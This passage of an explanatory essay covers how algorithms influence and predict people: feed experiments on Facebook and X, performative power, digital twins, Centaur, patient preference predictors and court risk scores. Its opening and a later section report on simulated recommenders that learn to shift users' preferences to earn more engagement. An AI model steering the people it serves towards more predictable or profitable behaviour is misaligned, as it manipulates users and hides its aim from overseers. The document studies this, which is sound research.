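All these results come from simulated users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. But companies do use long-horizon methods. They mention reinforcement-learning work at YouTube and Meta that significantly improved real-world performance, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems. This makes it more likely that the incentive is present on some large platforms, but it doesn't show whether any trained system has acted on it.

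X's published feed looks more like the next-click kind, since it scores each post by what one viewer is likely to do with it. But if a company tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one that brings the most people back a month later, that choice could work like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' game. This could happen without any engineer intending it, and it would not be visible in the code that ranks a single post.

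*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) also distinguishes *learning* from *steering*. A firm that only learns fits its predictions to people as they are, while a firm that steers also profits from moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or sell. The paper lists randomised tests on live users as one way for a firm to account for its own effect on them. How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how much it can change its users' behaviour.

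### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues call this quantity *performative power*: the largest average change in its users' behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In symbols,

P = max over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

Here *z*(*u*) is what a user does now, *z*_f(*u*) is what the same user would do if the firm adopted algorithm *f*, "dist" is the distance between the two, and E is the expected value. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest ceiling that no available change exceeds.)

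Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of cookery videos a day, and a new ranking would change this to 16, 20 and 27. The changes are 6, 0 and 3 minutes, an average of 3, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. If no other ranking would produce a larger average change, the platform's performative power over their cookery viewing is 3 minutes a day. Researchers can rarely try every ranking, but performative power is at least as large as the average change from any one of them.

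Measuring performative power doesn't require knowing what a firm intends, and the measure applies well beyond feeds. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), for example, a traffic-forecasting service's power is how much it can alter traffic by changing its published forecasts. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do almost no better than learn from existing data. In their economic model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and competition can reduce that power to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

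*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the power of search engines in an experiment with 85 people. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the results of their everyday searches at random before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension left the results in their original order, people clicked the first ordinary result 43 per cent of the time. When it swapped the first two results, the same link received 24 per cent of clicks. When it moved the link down two places, the link lost more than half its clicks.

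When an extension swapped the order of Google's search results, whichever link came first got the most clicks on average. People's existing preferences alone therefore didn't determine where they clicked. Relevance also mattered, because Google's first choice drew more clicks at the top of the page than other links did there. Feedback from an early trial gave no sign that users noticed the swaps.

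The researchers designed the experiment around an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Losing almost half the clicks on a link is serious for a rival shop, but the person searching may just buy the same kettle from another seller. The experiment measured where people clicked within moments of seeing a page. A platform can have great power over those clicks without changing what anyone wants, so researchers have to ask people about their opinions to find out whether feeds change them.

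### Switching the algorithm off

The largest early attempt to measure this was a set of experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of consenting users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

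Two other experiments in the project also produced no change in attitudes. One reduced the amount of reshared content, and the other reduced content from people and pages that shared the user's politics, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center podcast with Andy Guess. Garcia (2023) interpreted the results as showing the limits of adjusting feeds to make people less polarised, in the *Nature* commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*.

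The chronological-feed experiment does not rule out that the ranked feed influenced people, although many people read these studies as showing that it didn't. The experiment took people off a ranked feed they were already using. If the feed had influenced them earlier and the influence had lasted, removing it would have changed little, just as if the feed had never influenced them.

### Switching the algorithm on

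Gauthier and colleagues could test the effect of switching feeds in both directions in their seven-week experiment on X, because in 2023 the platform let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to a feed, paid them to stay on it, and compared those who had to switch with those who did not.

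The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
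| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on engagement and on every measure of opinion about policy and current events. People who moved to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to think the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The ranked feed did not change which party people supported, how they felt about the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects at the usual 5 per cent level.

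The political shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The estimate for all attitudes combined is also rather imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

The researchers examined what the two feeds contained and which accounts people followed to explain why switching off did not undo the effect. The ranked feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27 per cent more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear, and liberal posts 3 per cent more likely. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists' accounts. They still follow those accounts when they return to the chronological feed, so the posts keep appearing. By the end of the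 study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This mechanism is convincing, but it rests on less data than the main result. Only about 550 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and fewer still installed the extension that recorded their feeds. The different effects of switching the ranked feed on and off could also partly reflect differences between the two starting groups. The ranked feed was X's default, so anyone who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. These people were slightly older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who dislike having software pick their reading may also react differently when it does.

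Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four researchers not involved in the study. All four thought it rigorous, and most of their criticism concerned how far its findings generalise. Ramón Salaverría, who studies journalism at the University of Navarra, said seven weeks was too short to show effects over years. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that the participants were already frequent users and that X keeps changing its algorithm.

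Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the change in attitudes that the study found is a by-product of an algorithm that promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking might push people to the left on another platform or in another country. This explanation fits the data well, although Gauthier and colleagues also say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Elon Musk had bought the company in autumn 2022, but the experiment can't show whether his preferences affected the ranking, because it compared two feeds and did not examine why X had built either of them.

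### Moving hostile posts up or down

The ranked feed on X did not make people dislike the other party more over those seven weeks, but a more targeted change to the feed affected this dislike in only one week. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran an experiment on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The model marked posts that expressed at least four of the eight.

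The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how the extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved the marked posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Two control groups kept their ordinary feeds. A week later, the participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that either party's supporters reacted more strongly.

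The researchers compare these effects with about three years of change in American public opinion. That implies a national trend of only about 0.7 degrees a year, so the effect of one week is smaller than the comparison suggests. The estimates are also uncertain. The true increase in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the true decrease from 0.17 to 4.79. The two effects were about equal in size, which is puzzling because one group's exposure to hostile political posts fell by 91 per cent while the other's rose by only 23 per cent. The effect evidently isn't proportional to the number of posts.

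Emotions changed quickly and then faded. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more were about 5 points angrier. Neither difference was significant in a survey the day after the week-long experiment ended. That survey was too early to show whether the warmer or colder feelings towards the other party lasted.

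About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship. The researchers found no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts. A platform might therefore be able to show much less of this material without losing much business, although a study of this size could have missed an effect that mattered to advertisers.

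This experiment shows that people can use ranking to change how citizens feel about one another, in either direction and without most of them noticing. The researchers set the aim, and they chose which posts to move and which feelings to measure.

### Influence without a demonstrated aim

The field experiments provide good evidence that feeds can change opinions. The changes were small and did not affect party loyalty, though some probably outlasted the feed that caused them. None of the experiments shows that a deployed system selected posts to change its users, as the simulated recommenders did. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the X study "does not demonstrate massive manipulation or strong technological determinism". She also estimated that about 54 million American adults use X, so even small shifts could matter in a close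 election.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a definition that could settle whether a particular recommender aims to change its users' preferences. A recommender exploits its users' changeability if it would have learned to recommend something different when its recommendations couldn't affect preferences. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a commercial feed, but a company could attempt an approximate version. It would train a model of its users on past data, as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated users, and then train its recommender twice, once with the modeled users' preferences free to change and once with them fixed. Regulators could ask for the results.

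X and its users can still switch off the ranked feed, but this doesn't restore the opinions people would have had or remove the accounts they began to follow because of the feed. Cancelling a newspaper after reading it for years doesn't undo its influence either. The timing of a correction therefore matters. If a legislature ordered X to change its ranking the week after an election, the order could protect the next campaign but would do little about the one that had just ended.

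## Predicting people's choices and choosing on their behalf

Feeds influence people by changing what they see. Software could also take over a decision without influencing the person, by predicting what they would choose and then choosing it for them. Harari expects people to accept this once they believe that algorithms know them better than they know themselves. Researchers have tested part of this claim since the early 2010s by comparing software's predictions with what people say and do. These comparisons can show how accurate the predictions are, but not whether accuracy would give software any right to choose.

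### Personality from Facebook likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things users had liked, and compressed each row into at most 100 numbers. They then used regression to predict facts about the users from those numbers, and tested the predictions on users they had left out when fitting the model.

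Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model had an 85 per cent chance of correctly identifying which was which. Given one gay man and one straight man, the chance was 88 per cent. These percentages don't measure how often the model would classify a single person correctly, which is a harder task.

The researchers classed only 4.3 per cent of the men as gay, based on their profiles. A model with a score of 88 per cent could catch roughly 80 per cent of the gay men while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the others. Of every 1,000 men, it would flag 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so most of the flags would be wrong. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life. People also can't easily hide from such a model, because it relied mostly on popular likes such as Britney Spears. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users classed as gay had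 liked explicitly gay pages.

Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.43 for openness to experience and lower for the other traits. Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported a better result in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Their computer predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends. Only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy, according to Stanford University (2015). However, the friends filled in a ten-item form, while the participants' own scores came from 100 items.

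The comparison with friends is impressive, but it can't show that software knows people better than they know themselves, because the correct answers were people's own descriptions of themselves. The study comes closer to showing this when it uses the personality judgments to predict facts about people's lives, such as their substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments predicted some of the outcomes tested better than people's self-ratings did. But a personality score is a small part of what people know about themselves. They have better evidence of how much they drink, for example, than their conscientiousness score.

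Later work suggests that 0.56 was unusually high. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of predictions from social media data in which correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and another in which they averaged about 0.3.

### Imitating one person with a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can predict a person's answer to almost any question. Researchers collect information about the person through an interview or a long survey. They give this to the model, tell it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers to new questions with the person's own. The simulated person is often called a digital twin, although in most studies all the twins are the same model given information about different people.

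In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. Participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

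The simulations gave the same answer as the person to about 69 per cent of the survey questions. People also changed some of their own answers, repeating only 81 per cent of them two weeks later. The researchers therefore calculated

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency = 0.69 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.85.

The claim that AI can simulate people with 85 per cent accuracy refers to normalised accuracy, which is the share of a person's answers the model matches divided by the share the person matches when answering again. Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but a normalised accuracy of 1 would not mean perfect knowledge of the person. Suppose someone has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box 10 per cent of the time. If they answer the questions twice, their answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens (0.9 ×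 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82 per cent of the time. A model that knew their settled views would match 90 per cent of their answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10.

It also helps to know how well a person's choices can be predicted without any information about them. Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and leaving out 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview.

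| Source of the prediction | Match with the person's answers | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Predicting the most common answer for every participant would already score 0.75. The best simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and participants' consistency with their own answers. This is a substantial achievement, but people's own answers still predicted what they would say better than the simulation did.

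Some of the simulation's success also comes from looking up answers in the interviews, which contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Accuracy without individuality

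A model can be highly accurate without distinguishing between people. Suppose 80 of 100 people support a new swimming pool and 20 oppose it. A model that predicts "support" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time. If people repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.89, but it identifies none of the 20 opponents.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, looked for this problem in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. They based each twin on one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

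| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person made its predictions barely more accurate than giving it only their age, sex, income, politics and similar facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people with higher scores also have twins with higher scores. Correlation can improve without accuracy. For example, two people might rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is wrong by one point, and their answers don't show which person scored higher. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but they are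 in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Park and colleagues found the same problem in their 2026 revision when they gave the model only demographic facts, but not when they gave it interviews and surveys. The simulation's answers then matched the person's 73 per cent of the time and a generic simulation's 64 per cent of the time. The two studies' results may differ because of the newer model, the interviews, or the questions, since survey answers predict other survey answers well. Peng and colleagues deliberately used many unfamiliar tasks, and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better on them.

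Other work supports the more cautious view. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several models on decision problems and found average accuracies of 68 to 72 per cent, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality often stayed close to what is typical of people in general, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

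The economic games are probably the best test of whether a simulation could choose for someone, because participants' decisions affected how much money they got. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and when people made the same choices again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The two-hour conversations helped the model predict people's survey answers but not their choices about money.

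### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a model on people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The tasks included picking between slot machines, remembering letters and choosing between lotteries.

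The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of the training. It predicted these choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. Centaur's average error was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. These errors are negative logarithms of probabilities, so Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), and the specialised models gave it about 57 per cent (e^−0.56).

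Centaur made most of these predictions with access to the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Musslick (2025) distinguishes between predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones and producing a plausible series of choices unaided. Binz and colleagues also ran the second, harder test in three experiments. In one slot-machine task, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored the options similarly. This shows that it can behave like a plausible participant, but not that it can reproduce a particular person's choices.

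Critics suspect that Centaur relies heavily on simple patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that it could outperform the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without participants' earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test that replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". If Centaur relied on the instructions, it should then have failed to predict people who had seen the real ones, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It did worse than with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

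Some critics object that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. This matters to psychologists, but a company that wants to predict purchases may not care why people buy things. The shortcut matters more for the takeover claim, because a model that depends on someone's last twenty choices will be least reliable when they face a new kind of decision, such as whether to have an operation. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins, it also did worse than an ordinary GPT model.

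### Choosing for patients, voters and shoppers

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no written instructions for their treatment in case they can't communicate. A relative or other surrogate then usually decides. In many countries the surrogate must follow *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to a review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026). Many also find the responsibility very stressful.

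In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, then use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would prefer. Critics replied that a patient's own values should guide treatment, rather than what people of the same age, sex or religion tend to want.

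*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that uses a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as social media posts. This answers the objection only if the model actually uses that material. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had plenty of personal material but still gave answers close to those of a model with only demographic facts.

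A predictor's errors could also all be in the same direction. Zhang and Ma used a vaccination problem that tests whether people prefer the risk of doing nothing to a smaller risk from acting. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but when five of the models simulated people, only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent refused, depending on the model. If the same tendency appeared in hospitals, a predictor would recommend treatment for many patients who would have refused it. Researchers can check a predictor on people who are still able to answer, but nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity whether the prediction was right.

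Peng and colleagues mention that promoters also want digital twins to negotiate, work or even date for people. Similar software could vote or shop for them. The risks depend a good deal on who authorises the system and whether anyone can correct it in time.

| Use | Who would authorise it | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's wishes | The patient in advance, or the surrogate and doctors who consult it | The surrogate, doctors or a court, but not the patient |
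| Voting | The citizen, under a law that allows such votes | The citizen before the vote closes, and usually nobody afterwards |
| Negotiating | The person it represents | That person, until an agreement becomes binding |
| Shopping | The buyer, who sets a budget and gives access to payment | The buyer, through cancellation, returns or a dispute with the bank |

AI delegates can predict most people's votes correctly and still get the collective result wrong. Suppose 480 of 1,000 citizens support a tax and 520 oppose it. If their delegates misjudge 10 per cent of each side, the tax gets 432 + 52 = 484 votes and still fails. If the delegates are right about every supporter but misjudge 10 per cent of the opponents, it gets 480 + 52 = 532 votes and passes. The second set of delegates reverses the result even though it is more accurate, at 94.8 per cent against 90 per cent.

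The digital twins tested by Peng and colleagues had shared biases. They were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for universal healthcare and more favourable to regulating fees. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising, which could be a problem if such software ever votes on rules for AI. The twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people, so delegates with the same flaws would represent those citizens better than others.

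Shopping mistakes are usually much easier to reverse. If an agent buys the wrong kettle, the buyer can return it and stop using the agent. But if the kettle works well, the buyer may not notice that a similar one was cheaper. The company that built the agent also decides how it compares sellers. A search engine with the same commercial interests at least lets the buyer choose among the results.

### A predicted choice and an actual choice

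Letting an AI choose for people is open to a philosophical objection even if it can predict their choices perfectly. Suppose Anna's sister knows with certainty that Anna will vote for the Greens. If she fills in Anna's ballot, the result is the same, but Anna hasn't voted. Choosing partly means considering the reasons and taking responsibility for the outcome, and her sister can't do either for her by predicting her vote. Anna also loses the chance to change her mind on the way to the polling station.

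People can change their minds, which is also a practical problem for digital twins. Zhang and Ma used data from people who answered questions at several points during the Covid-19 pandemic. Giving the models the date and information about what was happening at the time made little consistent difference to their accuracy. A twin may therefore keep representing someone as they were when they filled in the survey.

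One reply is that people already let others decide for them. They give relatives power of attorney, let unions negotiate their pay and appoint proxies to vote their shares. If Anna is free to ask her sister to handle her money, it is hard to see why she shouldn't be free to ask a program.

This reply refutes the view that nobody may choose for another person, but it doesn't show that accurate prediction is enough to give someone that right. Anna's sister may handle her money because Anna appointed her, can dismiss her and can hold her to account. A stranger who predicted Anna's spending more accurately would have no right to her bank account. Accuracy can be a good reason to appoint a proxy, but the proxy's authority comes from being appointed.

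The objection is weakest for patients who have lost capacity. They can't make the choice, so a predictor doesn't take it from them, and the surrogate is already trying to predict what they would want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) describes choosing what the patient would have wanted as a way of respecting their former autonomy. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the ethical claim that others should act on it. A model could help with the factual question, but families, doctors and courts would still have to decide how much weight to give the prediction.

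*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes a remaining worry that the population-based predictors threaten autonomy by relying on facts such as race or income. More accurate models won't resolve the disagreement over using such facts. Someone who cares only about predicting the patient's choice correctly will use any fact that improves the prediction, while someone who thinks respect also requires acting on the patient's own reasons will reject some of those facts, even if the prediction gets worse.

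### Why predictability is not control

Predicting people's choices is different from controlling them, and either can happen without the other, though people often treat being predictable as being under someone's control. A neighbour may know that Anna leaves for work at eight every morning but be unable to make her leave at nine. Locking a door controls where people can go, even if nobody has predicted where they want to go.

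Predicting what people will do gives someone power over them when that someone can also act on them. Kosinski and colleagues cite an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant, then sent them well-timed offers. The retailer could influence these customers because it could send them offers and some would respond. Similarly, a risk score matters to a defendant because a judge can detain them. Performative power measures this ability as the amount by which a firm could change its users' behaviour, and a firm could predict its users perfectly while having very little of it.

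Steering people also requires predicting how an intervention will change their behavior. The retailer needs to know what a customer will buy with a voucher and without one, since it gains nothing by sending vouchers to people who would have bought the same things anyway. Park and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by running five psychology experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects (a correlation of 0.92), but even the best-informed ones overestimated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Someone who used them to plan a persuasion campaign might pick the right message but overestimate how many people it would persuade.

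## Risk scores in courts, welfare and other public services

A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or claim a benefit wrongly. Predicting one event is usually easier than imitating a whole person, but it can do more harm, because an official who sees the score may be able to jail someone, send an investigator to their home or stop their income. People also can't opt out of the courts the way they can close an app whose feed they dislike. Researchers use the term *algorithmic governance* when public bodies use algorithms to make, recommend or prepare such decisions.

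### From records to a decision

Judges in Kentucky decide whether someone who has been arrested can wait for trial at home or must first put up money. In 2018, one man there spent 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay $7,500, as McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, recounts. Between 2011 and 2013, a score reached the judge's decision in six stages:

1. **Records.** Pretrial staff answered twelve questions about the defendant's address, income, charges, convictions, missed court dates and drug use.
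2. **Model.** Each answer carried points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7, for example, and having no settled local address added 2. The maximum was 24.
3. **Threshold.** A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge saw only this label.
4. **Recommendation.** From June 2011, state law recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It recommended nothing for the rest.
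5. **The official's response.** The judge could follow the recommendation or ignore it.
6. **Appeal.** The defendant could ask a court to change the bail, often from a cell.

Suppose a defendant has no settled address (2 points), no steady income (1), a pending case (7) and an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2). The total is 12, so the judge sees "moderate" and a recommendation against money bail. If the file also includes past drug abuse, the total rises to 14 and the judge no longer sees that recommendation.

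The points are a prediction, and choosing a cut-off and a recommendation based on them is a policy decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that the same prediction is compatible with many different recommendations. Kentucky's legislators could have recommended release for everyone below 18 points without changing anyone's score.

A clerk could calculate this score on paper. Other agencies use machine learning, in which a program works out from past cases which facts to count and how heavily. The two methods overlap, because designers often use statistical analysis to set the weights in a simple points system too. But machine learning tends to make a score harder to check. A defendant can add up twelve answers, but COMPAS, a commercial tool for American courts, has hundreds of inputs.

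### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to score 100,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent are claiming wrongly. The model flags 90 per cent of the wrongful claimants and 5 per cent of everyone else.

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- Wrong flags: 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or about 15 per cent, are right. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the model catches nine in ten wrongful claims. The model is also useful, since an investigator who picked claimants at random would be right only 1 per cent of the time.

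The agency could raise the threshold. If it then flagged 60 per cent of wrongful claimants and 1 per cent of the others, it would have 600 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so 38 per cent of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 400 wrongful claims instead of 100. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with an overpayment, and the agency can't use the model to decide that.

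The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. If an official phones the claimant and checks some payslips, most of the 4,950 people wrongly flagged lose an hour. If the computer sends a debt notice, they are all billed for money they don't owe. Review by officials helps, but many wrong flags can still get through. Suppose that, at the original threshold, officials clear 80 per cent of the wrong flags and uphold 95 per cent of the correct ones. The agency then acts against 855 people who claimed wrongly and 990 who did not.

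### Judges who ignore the score

The median judge in Kentucky overruled the computer's recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. People who worry about takeover often expect the opposite, that officials will show *automation bias*, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

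Virginia had a similar result with a tool meant to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter alternative went from 34 to 33 per cent. Some judges gave the alternative to about a fifth of the people the tool recommended for it, and others to almost 70 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely hear about a harmless person who is kept in jail.

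Albright studied the same Kentucky reform and found that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. This effect is larger than the change in releases, but the two findings can fit together because many defendants who face money bail pay it and go home anyway. The reform also required judges to consider the risk labels, which some judges had previously ignored. After accounting for that requirement, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off.

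The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted part of the blame for a bad outcome from them to the legislature. If so, whoever writes the recommendation can change thousands of decisions at once without removing anyone's discretion. Albright also cites a study of American immigration detention, in which releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall each change caused.

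Discretion can also reintroduce unequal treatment. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The Intercept (2020) reported that the difference was clearest for the "moderate" label, which judges were more likely to treat as a reason for cash bail when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the gap.

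### Whether overriding improves decisions

A judge who overrides a score might have important information that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there overrode 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

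To see who chose better, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look unskilled merely for taking more risks. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free, but the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

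On average, the judges' decisions led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points (15 per cent) higher than the algorithm's would have. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin.

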